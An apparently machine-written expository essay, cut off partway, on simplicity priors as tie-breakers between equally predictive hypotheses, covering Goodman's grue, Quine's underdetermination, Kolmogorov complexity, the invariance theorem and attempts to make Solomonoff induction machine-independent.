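# Simplicity priors and shared inductive biases as tie-breakers among equally predictive hypotheses

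## The question and two kinds of tie between hypotheses

A simplicity prior gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions higher starting probabilities. Philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it because evidence often fits several hypotheses equally well, and a learner (a person, an animal or a computer program) has to settle on one anyway. Whether simplicity is a good guide is a separate question from whether learners who all favour it will settle on the same hypothesis and so end up with the same picture of the world.

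Two rules fit the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One is doubling. In the other, the nth number is the largest number of regions you can cut a disc into by joining every pair of n points on its edge with straight chords. The rules first differ at the sixth number, which is 32 under doubling and 31 under the geometric rule. Someone who has seen only the first five numbers cannot tell from them which rule produced them, but will probably pick doubling.

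Whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well is the learner's inductive bias. In Bayesian statistics, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, the bias sits in the prior, the probability P(H) that a hypothesis H has before any data come in. Bayes' rule gives the probability after data D as P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D), where P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if H is true. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another cancels P(D):

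$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Doubling and the circle rule both produce the five numbers with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1. Their ratio is therefore 1, and the data don't change the odds between them.

A simplicity prior supplies those odds. It usually gives a hypothesis with a description of L bits a probability proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup>, so every extra bit halves the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling rule takes 20 bits in some fixed code and the circle rule takes 23. The odds are then 2<sup>−20</sup> to 2<sup>−23</sup>, or 8 to 1, and they are the same after the fifth number as before the first. If no other rule is in play, the learner should expect 32 next with probability 8/9 and 31 with probability 1/9.

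A sixth number of 31 would refute the doubling rule. Even an unreliable record of that number could overturn the prior. If a clerk copies each number correctly nine times in ten, then 31 has a likelihood of 0.9 under the circle rule and at most 0.1 under doubling, so the odds shift from 8 to 1 for doubling to at least 9 to 8 against it. Doubling's initial three-bit lead is small, but thirty-two such observations would be enough to erase even a lead of a hundred bits.

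### Ties that data can break and ties that they cannot

The two number rules are tied so far, meaning that they fit all the data up to now but disagree about some possible future data. Sober's *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002) gives a longer-lasting example, adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and its rival is that all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that. Every green emerald found so far fits both hypotheses, and finding a million more before 2050 would not change their relative odds. The first emerald that someone examines after 2050 will break the tie.

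Two hypotheses are in a permanent tie when they give the same predictions for every possible observation and differ only in internal structure. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1 for any data D, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

Permanent ties are easy to construct. For example, two weather stations in one valley might each report "rain" or "dry" every day, with each day independent of the last. Each station reports rain on half the days, and the two agree on 90% of days. In one model, a fair coin determines the first station's report, and the second station repeats it with probability 0.9. Another model swaps the stations. A third adds a latent variable, which is an unobserved variable that explains how the observations are related. In this model, the valley is truly rainy or dry with equal probability, and each station independently reports the true state with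 a probability of about 0.947. All three models give a probability of 0.45 to two reports of rain, 0.45 to two reports of dry, and 0.05 to each way of disagreeing, so no number of reports can distinguish them.

The first two models come from an observation in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). If a latent variable only has to make two observables independent once its value is fixed, then either observable can serve as the latent variable. The three models differ in their ontology, meaning the variables, entities and structure from which a hypothesis generates its predictions. Only one of the three ontologies includes a valley with a true state of the weather.

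The general point belongs to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In Quine (1975), *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, he held that beneath a body of observation there are "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways", a passage that Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, quotes. Quine's claim was about all possible data, so that even a complete record of everything observable would leave the theory of the world open. He did not mean that one can always write the same theory in other words. As Bergström explains, two theories count as rivals only if no reinterpretation, sentence by sentence, turns one into a logical equivalent of the other. One of Quine's own examples is the surface of a sphere, which Riemannian geometry can treat as a curved space in its own right and Euclidean geometry as a shape inside flat three-dimensional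 space. (The example is close to the line, since reading "great circle" for "straight line" converts a good deal of one geometry into the other.)

Whether a tie is permanent depends on what counts as a possible observation. The weather models are tied for someone who only reads the reports, but an experimenter who could pay the first station to report rain every day would have a new kind of evidence. If the second station copies the first, it will then report rain nine days in ten; on the other two models, read causally, it will still report rain five days in ten. A wider theory can also break a tie. Bergström points out that two theories with the same observable consequences may fit unequally well into a larger system that has support of its own, which is one reason why Quine often restricted his discussion to theories of the whole world. Many ties that look permanent in a small model could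 probably be broken in one of these ways.

### What predictive accuracy can justify

When hypotheses tie, Bayes' rule leaves their prior odds unchanged but doesn't justify them. One well-known defence of simplicity appeals to prediction to justify them. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, based this defence on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973.

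Suppose a scientist has a scatter of measurements and two families of curves to fit to them: straight lines, y = a + bx, with two adjustable parameters, and parabolas, y = a + bx + cx², with three. The best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line, because a line is a parabola with c = 0. But the extra parameter partly fits the noise in this particular batch of measurements, and the noise in the next batch will be different. The Akaike criterion corrects for this by scoring each family as

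$$\text{score} = \log(\text{likelihood of the best-fitting curve}) - k$$

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A parabola that improves the log-likelihood by 0.4 loses to the line; one that improves it by 3 wins. The score estimates how well a family, once fitted to the data at hand, will predict new data. Simplicity earns its place as a means to accuracy, and the data themselves help to settle how much of it to buy.

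None of this applies to a permanent tie. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions have the same predictive accuracy, whatever their structure, so accuracy cannot favour the simpler one. For example, the family y = a + (b + c)x has one more parameter than the family of straight lines y = a + bx, but it contains exactly the same lines. Fitted to the same data, both families yield the same line and the same forecasts. Penalising the second family for its extra parameter would therefore underestimate its predictive accuracy.

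Following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Sober concludes that the justification for preferring simpler theories when predictions differ gives no reason to choose between theories that make the same predictions. He leaves open whether simplicity has some other justification in that case. A Bayesian can still assign odds of 8 to 1 in favor of one of two permanently tied hypotheses, but no observation will ever count for or against those odds, and no forecast will depend on them, because both hypotheses make the same predictions.

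### Why every learner has a bias

When hypotheses are tied only so far, the choice of bias has consequences, and a learner cannot avoid making one. Machine-learning researchers call this the no-free-lunch result. As Sterkenburg (2026) summarizes it in *Solomonoff Induction*, every learning algorithm comes with restrictive assumptions that let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Precise versions of the result have to specify the learning problem and what counts as success, and for weak enough specifications a free lunch does exist. But a simple argument shows why the result holds for prediction. Given any computer program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a digit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence,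 so it follows a rule, but the program will never learn that rule. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and it applies to every program that anyone could actually run.

### Three claims about simplicity

So every learner has some bias, and simplicity is the usual candidate. Discussions of simplicity often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that learners prefer simple hypotheses, that they measure simplicity the same way, and that they therefore end up with the same ontology.

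The claim that learners prefer simple hypotheses has almost no content unless someone has fixed a measure of simplicity beforehand, because any prior can pass for a simplicity prior. If each hypothesis gets a description whose length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability (rounded up), the probable hypotheses become the short ones. For example, a learner who gives odds of 8 to 1 to the circle rule over doubling prefers the simpler hypothesis in a code that uses 20 bits for the circle rule and 23 for doubling. Sterkenburg makes the general point that "simple" is relative to a choice of description lengths in the same way that "probable" is relative to a choice of probabilities.

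Whether learners share such a measure is much less obvious. Goodman's emeralds are the standard example of the problem. A thing is "grue" if it is green before 2050 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2050 and green afterwards. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are green before 2050 and blue afterwards". In a language with words for grue and bleen but none for green and blue, the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the first needs a clause about 2050. Two learners who speak these different languages can both prefer the shortest description, see the same emeralds, and favor opposite hypotheses until 2050. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a chosen machine, limits this dependence on language but does not remove it.

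The trouble also arises without invented words. Sober describes a dispute in psychology between egoism, on which every ultimate motive is self-interested, and pluralism, on which some are altruistic. Egoism posits fewer kinds of ultimate desire but requires people to have an extra belief, that helping others will benefit themselves, so which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts desires or beliefs. Even people who count the same thing can weigh it differently. The Bayesian information criterion, a rival to Akaike's, also counts adjustable parameters, but its penalty for each is half the logarithm of the sample size, or about 2.3 for 100 measurements. If a parabola improves the log-likelihood by 1.5, it scores better than the line under Akaike's criterion but worse under the Bayesian one.

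When a tie is permanent, no evidence can settle disagreements about which hypothesis is simpler. Bergström compares general relativity, including the mathematics physicists need to test it, with the same theory plus Gödel's axiom of constructibility, an axiom of set theory that he thinks adds no observable consequences. He thinks the theory is better without the axiom, perhaps because it is simpler. Quine, however, thought that simplicity and economy were reasons to accept the axiom.

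Two learners who measure simplicity in exactly the same way can still end up with different ontologies. The two copying models of the weather stations are mirror images, so any code that treats the stations alike gives both models descriptions of equal length. The prior odds are therefore 1 to 1, and the data don't change them. Something other than simplicity will decide which model a learner uses, perhaps only which station the learner heard of first.

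A shared measure of simplicity does not guarantee a shared ontology, but ontologies may still converge in practice. Wentworth and Lorell think they mostly do, and point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already largely narrowed down what a word might refer to. This is good evidence that humans divide the world into similar categories. It is weaker evidence about the role of simplicity, because babies and their parents also have similar brains and environments, and Wentworth and Lorell look for the explanation in a condition on latent variables rather than in description length.

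Albert Einstein made a similar observation about physics. In a 1918 address that Bergström quotes, he granted that any number of theoretical systems might in principle be equally justified, but held that in practice one had always proved superior to the rest. Bergström doubts that anyone could show this for all conceivable rivals, and he has another explanation for the consensus. A stationary spot of light in a completely dark room seems to move, and people who watch it alone see it move in very different ways. When asked to describe the movement in front of one another, they soon converge on a common account. Scientists who read each other's papers may come to agree on which theory is simplest in the same way.

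## Kolmogorov complexity and the constant in the invariance theorem

The odds of 8 to 1 for doubling over the circle rule depended on a code in which doubling took 20 bits and the circle rule 23. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure of description length that seems to avoid choosing a code for each problem. Under this measure, any computer program that prints an object and then halts is a description of that object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that ten thousand 1s in a row contain little information, because a one-line loop prints them. The only part of the loop that grows with the length of the row is the number of 1s, and 10,000 takes 14 bits. A short program can also print the digits of π, even though they look random.

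A reference machine U is a computer, or the interpreter of a programming language, that reads a string of bits p as its program and may eventually output a string U(p). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. The string x can be a hypothesis, written for instance as the text of a theory or as a program that generates the theory's predictions. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> programs have under 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits have a complexity below 990. No program can compute K<sub>U</sub>(x) for every x, although a very slow one can approach it from above.

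(For the probabilities 2<sup>−K</sup> to add up to no more than 1, no program may be the beginning of another program. The arguments below work with or without that restriction.)

A machine U is universal if, for every machine V, there is a string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. The prefix v is an interpreter for V, written for U. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that Solomonoff called this prefix the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other.

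Now take any string x and let p be its shortest program on V, so that p has K<sub>V</sub>(x) bits. Put the interpreter in front of it. Since U(vp) = V(p) = x, the combined string vp is a program for x on U. It may not be the shortest one, but the shortest one cannot be longer, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |v|$$

If V is also universal, it has an interpreter u for U, and the same argument gives K<sub>V</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>U</sub>(x) + |u|. The two complexities of every string x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. This is the invariance theorem, and the largest difference over all strings is the invariance constant of the two machines.

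Programmers can use the proof's construction in practice. The programmer justine (2022) suggested putting a 383-byte interpreter at the front of compressed files so that people without software for the format could still unpack them. This would add 383 bytes to each file, regardless of its size.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* was well defined for practical purposes. That seems right for a novel whose complexity presumably runs to millions of bits. But a simplicity prior compares two hypotheses by the difference between their complexities, which can be small even when both complexities are large.

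### One constant for all strings, or a machine for each string

For any two fixed universal machines, a single constant bounds the difference between the complexities they assign to a string, and the same constant works for every string. No constant bounds this difference if someone can choose a machine to suit a particular string.

Suppose x has a complexity of 500 on U. Its complexity is 3 on a machine V that outputs x when given the program 111 and runs p on U when given 0p. V is still universal, because it can do everything U does with programs one bit longer. Another universal machine, W, raises the complexity of x to 5,000. Given 0p, W runs p on U but loops forever if the result is x. The only other programs W accepts are 4,500 ones followed by a program for U, which it runs on U. The shortest program for x on W is therefore 5,000 bits long, while the complexity of every other string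 is only one bit higher than on U. Universal machines built in the same way can give x any complexity from 1 upwards.

Grünwald and Vitányi call a statement about a single string, such as K(a) = b, "not very meaningful". Bauwens and colleagues add that on some universal machines every string has an even complexity, and on others every string has an odd one.

The same construction can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses. Suppose h<sub>1</sub> has a complexity of 20 bits on U and h<sub>2</sub> has a complexity of 500 bits. Let V output h<sub>2</sub> when its program is "1" and run p on U when its program is "0p". On V, h<sub>1</sub> then has a complexity of 21 bits, because its shortest program is a 0 followed by the 20-bit program for U, and h<sub>2</sub> has a complexity of 1 bit.

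| Machine | Complexity of h<sub>1</sub> | Complexity of h<sub>2</sub> | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 20 | 500 | 2<sup>480</sup> to 1 for h<sub>1</sub> (about 3 × 10<sup>144</sup> to 1) |
| V | 21 | 1 | 2<sup>20</sup> to 1 for h<sub>2</sub> (about a million to 1) |

Two learners could each use one of these two machines, apply the same formula 2<sup>−K</sup>, and see the same data, which both hypotheses fit. One would be practically certain of h<sub>1</sub> and the other of h<sub>2</sub>.

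The example is consistent with the invariance theorem. V needs only the bit 1 to produce h<sub>2</sub> because the long description of h<sub>2</sub> is built into V. An interpreter v for V, followed by the bit 1, is a program for h<sub>2</sub> on U. Every program for h<sub>2</sub> on U has at least 500 bits, so v has at least 499 bits.

### How large a lead has to be

The theorem also has a positive consequence. Suppose h<sub>1</sub> is simpler than h<sub>2</sub> on U by g bits. Moving to V can lengthen the shortest description of h<sub>1</sub> by at most |u| bits and shorten that of h<sub>2</sub> by at most |v| bits. Hence

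$$K_V(h_2) - K_V(h_1) \ge g - (|u| + |v|)$$

If the lead g is greater than the sum of the two interpreter lengths, h<sub>1</sub> is simpler on both machines, so learners using either machine will rank the two hypotheses alike. In the reversal above, |u| is 1 and |v| is at least 499, so a lead of 480 bits was not enough.

How much agreement this provides depends on how long interpreters are. Some of the shortest belong to a language that the computer scientist John Tromp designed to make such constants explicit. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, based it on the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function applied to other functions. In his code, 00 opens a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in 0 stands for a variable, so the function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. The language's universal machine,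 written in the language itself, took 236 bits in 2006. Tromp later shortened it to 232 bits, or 29 bytes, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*. The same machine takes 650 bytes in the programming language C, according to *Most functional*, a page of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC).

| Interpreter for | Written in | Length in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic, a relative of the lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 124 | Tromp |
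| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Machine code | 3,064 | justine |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | IOCCC |
| Turing machines, in a design by Roger Penrose | Itself | 5,495 | Tromp |
| An everyday programming language | Another everyday language | 10,000 to 100,000 (rough guess) | Bauwens and colleagues |

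The condition needs an interpreter in each direction. For Brainfuck and the byte version of binary lambda calculus, the known interpreter is 829 bits long, and Tromp leaves the other as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers". A lead of 800 bits, which is worth prior odds of more than 10<sup>240</sup> to 1, is therefore not guaranteed to survive a switch between these two languages. Doubling's three-bit lead over the circle rule is far too small to be guaranteed to survive a switch between any pair of languages in the table.

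Bauwens and colleagues quote the mathematician Leonid Levin, who thought a constant of a few hundred bits can be too large because complexity appears in the exponent in a number of constructions. For these, he considered only a constant of some tens of bits acceptable in practice. A simplicity prior is one such construction, so a 100-bit change in relative complexity changes the odds by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

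A thousand tails in a row make people doubt that a coin is fair, even though a fair coin is just as unlikely to produce any other particular sequence of a thousand tosses. The thousand tails are suspicious because they have a short description. Bauwens and colleagues measure the evidence against a fair coin by multiplying the probability of the sequence by 2 to the power of its complexity. A 1,000-toss sequence with a complexity of 970 then counts as a one-in-a-billion event, but a different machine could add 30 bits to its complexity and make the same sequence look ordinary. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using any particular complexity function as a standard for statistical proof in court.

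The interpreter lengths are worst-case bounds, and the actual differences in program length may be much smaller. Tromp's program for the prime numbers takes 167 bits. A compact Haskell program for them takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits, which is only 17 bits more, although a Haskell interpreter would surely take thousands. The programs present the primes in different forms, and nobody has shown that either is the shortest possible. One example proves little, but languages designed for general use would plausibly rank most ordinary hypotheses in much the same order. If so, the agreement comes from something the languages share, such as arithmetic and loops as basic operations, and the invariance theorem doesn't explain it.

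### Grue and the gruesome machine

The machine that outputs h<sub>2</sub> on the program "1" looks rigged, but that may not be enough reason to dismiss the problem, because Goodman's "grue" suggests that rigging is hard to define. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could say that "green" is the word with a date in its definition.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to machines. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is roughly the probability that a universal machine outputs it from random input bits. Every program of length L that produces the sequence adds 2<sup>−L</sup>, so short programs contribute the most. Suppose a learner has seen ten 0s and wants to predict the next digit. In Python, two lines are enough to print 0 forever. Neth's program for ten 0s followed by 1s forever needs six lines, because it has to keep count. Neth offers both as toy examples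 and doesn't claim that they are the shortest. On a "natural" machine like this one, the learner will expect another 0. On Neth's "gruesome" machine, the sequence that changes is simpler, so the learner will expect a 1. Which machine counts as natural depends on which operations one takes as primitive.

Changing Python's print command so that it flips every digit after the tenth produces a gruesome machine without storing any hypothesis in it. The two-line program that used to print only 0s now prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, and the six-line program that used to print ten 0s and then 1s now prints only 0s. Every program keeps its length, so the two sequences swap complexities. The two Solomonoff priors are the same except that 0 and 1 are swapped after the tenth digit. If a learner using ordinary Python sees ten 0s and gives probability 0.99 to the next digit being 0, a learner using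 gruesome Python gives 0.99 to it being 1.

The two sequences match through the tenth digit and differ at the eleventh. Neth grants that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, but until the learners see the eleventh digit, the formula gives neither of them a reason to switch machines.

Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that for any finite set of hypotheses, the relative probabilities in a Solomonoff prior depend entirely on the choice of description language. Any computable way of assigning hypotheses to strings counts as a language, so one can rearrange finitely many strings to give any chosen hypothesis the shortest one. A further theorem shows that however much evidence a scientist has collected, each member of a finite set of hypotheses that have survived it is the simplest in some language.

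In that second theorem, someone chooses the language after seeing the data. A learner who chooses a language beforehand may well find that only one simple hypothesis fits the evidence. So the theorems show that we can't conclude two learners will agree just because both use a universal language, but they don't show that two actual learners will disagree.

Muhlstein also argues that no language is privileged, because whichever one we take as the default, every other language needs an interpreter and so counts as more complex. However, the interpreters can have very different lengths, so the choices are not completely symmetric.

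In the reversal example, V needs one bit to imitate U, while U needs at least 499 bits to imitate V. This asymmetry is large enough that searching for a privileged machine may still be worthwhile. Muhlstein concedes that some of the paper's results are "rather informal".

Muhlstein argues that simplicity nevertheless feels objective because people inherit their priors. In this account, those priors already reflect a great deal of learning through evolution, culture and earlier science, so people start with similar, well-adapted ideas of what is simple and mistake them for a feature of the world. The paper offers no data for this, but the explanation would account for agreement between people without relying on the invariance theorem.

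A stricter definition of the reference machine might also exclude odd cases. Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff's universality is stricter because it requires that the machine can simulate any other machine by adding a fixed interpreter prefix to that machine's programs. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can be optimal, since one can pad any program with one or two extra bits, but it cannot be universal.

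Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine there is a universal one that gives every string the same complexity, so the stronger requirement excludes no complexity function. A program that begins with a long run of 0s is never the shortest description of anything, because one can shorten it by replacing the run with a count of its length. One can therefore use those programs to install a universal machine without changing the complexity of any string. They also observe that other researchers seem not to have later used specific machines that Levin and Chaitin proposed, either in practice or in theory.

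### Dictionaries between permanently tied theories

If two theories will always predict equally well, no data can outweigh the constant, so the choice of machine can permanently determine which theory counts as simpler. Such theories are also often easy to translate into each other, which keeps their complexities close.

Let T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> be two such theories, and let A be a dictionary, a program that rewrites T<sub>1</sub> as T<sub>2</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> as T<sub>1</sub>. For the two weather models in which one station copies the other, A only has to swap the names of the stations. Because U is universal, it has a prefix a that makes it run a program and pass the result through the dictionary, so that U(ap) = A(U(p)). Putting a in front of the shortest program for T<sub>1</sub> gives a program for T<sub>2</sub>, and the reverse works too:

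$$|K_U(T_1) - K_U(T_2)| \le |a|$$

If the prefix takes 60 bits, the complexities of the two theories differ by at most 60 bits, however long the theories are.

Let V be the machine that runs U and passes the output through the dictionary, V(p) = A(U(p)). A program that produces T<sub>1</sub> on U produces T<sub>2</sub> on V, and vice versa, so the two theories swap complexities exactly. If T<sub>1</sub> was simpler by 40 bits on U, T<sub>2</sub> is simpler by 40 bits on V. (Gruesome Python works the same way, with a dictionary that flips digits.) Suppose also that applying the dictionary twice returns every string to its original form, as swapping two names does. Then no string's complexity changes by more than 60 bits between U and V. People who agreed to use only machines within 60 bits of U could therefore still disagree about which theory is simpler.

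Bauwens and colleagues describe a way to make a dictionary cheaper still. They define a new machine U′ by two rules:

$$U'(1p) = U(p), \qquad U'(0p) = A(U'(p))$$

A program that starts with 1 runs as before, and a leading 0 makes the machine translate the output of the rest of the program. Each string's complexity is at most one bit higher than it was on U, but translation now takes only one bit. The prior odds between T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> are therefore at most 2 to 1 in either direction, where on U they could have been as high as 2<sup>60</sup> to 1. Bauwens and colleagues designed this trick to shrink the constants in mathematical proofs, and they show that one machine can make a hundred chosen operations available at ten bits each.

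Two theories can be linked by a short dictionary and still differ in substance, as the copying models do on which station influences which. Other pairs are the same theory in different words, such as the straight lines written with one slope parameter or with two, and for those the disagreement is harmless.

Some permanently tied theories have no short dictionary in one direction, and for these a simplicity prior can favour the same theory even when the machine changes. Suppose someone takes the model with a true state of the weather and adds a serial number for the valley, which is 10,000 random bits long and affects nothing. A short program can delete the number, but a program that adds it has to contain it, and almost no such number has a much shorter description. The plain model is therefore simpler by close to 10,000 bits. Two machines that can each interpret the other with a 2,000-bit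 program will both favour the plain model by about 6,000 bits or more.

The two versions of general relativity on which Bergström and Quine would have differed are at the other extreme. A short program can add Gödel's axiom of constructibility to one or delete it from the other, so their complexities can differ by little more than the length of that program. On a machine that includes the axiom by default, leaving it out would take an extra instruction, so the version with the axiom, which Quine favoured, would be simpler.

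## Two replies to machine dependence

Defenders of a universal simplicity prior have two main answers to rigged and gruesome machines. One is that some reference machines are more natural than others, so learners have a reason to use the natural ones. The other is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering, because enough data will bring learners with different machines to the same predictions.

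### Ranking computers by how hard they are to emulate

The rigged machine V, which stored a 500-bit hypothesis under a one-bit program, could emulate the ordinary machine U with one extra bit, while U needed at least 499 extra bits to emulate V. Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, tried to turn this asymmetry into a measure of naturalness. If unnatural computers are hard to emulate, then a process that moves randomly from one emulated computer to the next should rarely arrive at an unnatural one. The share of time it spends at each computer could then serve as that computer's weight, and a weighted average over all computers would give probabilities that don't depend on any one of them.

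The process moves between universal computers by feeding the current one a single bit. After a universal computer C reads a bit b, it acts as a new computer that responds to any further input y as C responds to b followed by y. At least one of the two computers that C can become, by reading a 0 or a 1, is universal. If only one is, the process moves to it, and if both are, it tosses a fair coin to choose. From V, the process always moves straight to U, because V behaves exactly like U after reading a 0 and can only print its stored hypothesis after reading a 1. To get back from U to V, the process has to feed U the whole of the long interpreter, and random bits will hardly ever spell that out.

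A process of this kind, in which each move depends only on the present position, is a Markov process. Müller needed it to have a stationary distribution, which is a set of weights w that add up to 1 and that a further step leaves unchanged:

$$w(U) = \sum_{V} w(V)\, T(V \to U)$$

Here T(V → U) is the probability of moving from V to U in one step.

Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal computers. The proof uses an infinite sequence of computers M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub>, … in which M<sub>i</sub> starts by reading i bits. If they are all 0, M<sub>i</sub> turns into an ordinary universal computer, so it is universal too. Otherwise it turns into M<sub>i+1</sub>. The process moves from M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>2</sub> with probability 1/2, from M<sub>2</sub> to M<sub>3</sub> with probability 3/4, and from M<sub>3</sub> to M<sub>4</sub> with probability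 7/8. The product of the whole sequence of probabilities is about 0.289, so a process that reaches M<sub>1</sub> has at least a 28% chance of never returning. In the long run, the share of time it spends at any given computer falls to zero. Müller compares M<sub>1</sub> to a computer virus because each computer in the sequence emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

A second proof shows more clearly why the idea fails. Any computable relabelling of output strings, such as swapping every 0 and 1, can be applied to the outputs of every computer. The relabelled computers emulate each other exactly as the originals did, so a computer and its relabelled version must have the same weight. Each string can be relabelled as infinitely many others, so all of them would need the same probability. But infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot add up to 1.

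Gruesome Python is ordinary Python with 0 and 1 swapped after the tenth digit of output. Because this only relabels outputs, Müller's method cannot favour ordinary Python over it. Stationary weights do exist on some smaller sets of computers, but if such a set contains the swapped version of each of its members, the resulting prior gives eleven 0s the same probability as ten 0s followed by a 1, so it does not help predict the eleventh digit.

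Choosing a set that leaves out the gruesome machines would require a criterion other than the weights. Müller shows that if the weights exist for one set of computers, they also exist for the set of relabelled computers. Müller also knew of no interesting set for which the weights exist. Physicists have the same freedom of choice when they describe a box of gas as a string of bits. They can list the particles' positions or velocities first, and a computable relabelling turns one format into the other.

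Müller concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence must fail. This goes beyond the theorems, but it is convincing for any method that uses only facts about which machines emulate which, since relabelling leaves those facts unchanged. Other facts could distinguish the machines, such as which operations take few resources in a brain or on a silicon chip. A machine chosen this way would be natural for a certain kind of learner, and learners built differently might choose another.

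### Averaging over machines

One could also choose the weights in some other way and average anyway. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what that achieves. Young's learner gives every universal machine U<sub>i</sub> a positive weight H(U<sub>i</sub>) and uses the average of their Solomonoff priors:

$$P_H(x) = \sum_i H(U_i)\, P_{U_i}(x)$$

A computer must be able to approximate the weights from below. Young proves that every such average is the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine. This is the less surprising half of the theorem, because each Solomonoff prior is already a weighted mixture of all the sources in a certain large class, and averaging these mixtures gives another mixture of the same sources.

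The other half is that every Solomonoff prior, including a gruesome one, is an average over all universal machines. Let P be the prior in question and let A be any average in which every machine has a positive weight. P is a mixture that includes A with some positive weight, so one can remove a small portion δ of A from P and rescale what is left to get P′ = (P − δA)/(1 − δ). Young shows that P′ is again the Solomonoff prior of a universal machine. Rearranging gives

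$$P = (1-\delta)\,P' + \delta A$$

This average gives every machine some weight, but it may give nearly all the weight to the machine behind P′. So two learners who both average over all machines may still disagree about the eleventh digit as sharply as before. Young accepts that the result depends on the weights in the same way that Solomonoff's original method depends on the machine.

Averaging does help a learner who sees many separate sequences from the same source. After each sequence, the learner gives more weight to the machines that assigned it a high probability, and starts the next sequence with the new weights. But this lets data correct a poor choice, which is the other reply.

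### Natural machines without a formula

Defenders often treat machines like V as curiosities. To build V, an engineer would have to know the 500-bit hypothesis beforehand and wire it into the hardware. Under one proposed test, a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. If U were the reference machine and the limit were 300 bits, V would fail. But nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and choosing the most natural one would be circular. An earlier exploration of whether some machines are more natural than others was inconclusive, according to Neth.

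Even with an agreed machine, the test fails to exclude gruesome Python. It excludes machines that store a long arbitrary string, and gruesome Python stores none. An interpreter for it takes only a few lines of ordinary Python, because it just has to count to ten and swap the digits after that. Any limit generous enough to admit most real programming languages would therefore admit gruesome Python as well.

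Choosing a very small machine has the same weakness. Tromp's universal machine for binary lambda calculus fits into 232 bits, too few to contain a random 500-bit hypothesis, but a version that swaps digits after the tenth would probably not be much longer. A machine's size also depends on the language used to describe it, and the same machine is much longer in C.

A more promising defence appeals to background knowledge. By the time people see their first emerald, they have already seen leaves, stones and many other objects that did not change colour on a set date. A learner can place this background before the new data and predict from the combined sequence. If y is the background and x is the new data, the relevant length is the conditional complexity of x given y, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. For example, a thousand copies of a long,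 irregular text have high complexity, but their conditional complexity given the text is low, because the program only needs to repeat the text a thousand times.

Background knowledge defeats the gruesome machine in its original form. A learner who has already seen a million digits is long past the tenth and has corrected the error that the machine caused there. But another machine swaps 0 and 1 after digit 1,000,010. Writing 1,000,010 in binary takes 20 bits and writing 10 takes 4, so a million digits of background add only about 16 bits to the description of a machine that is about to go wrong. Background makes such machines somewhat more contrived, but it mainly helps learners who chose their machines before acquiring it.

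### The Solomonoff prior and its error bound

The reply that data wash out the choice of machine rests on a theorem about the Solomonoff prior. The machine U now reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one digit at a time, without ever erasing anything. The Solomonoff prior of a finite sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x when coin tosses supply the program:

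$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

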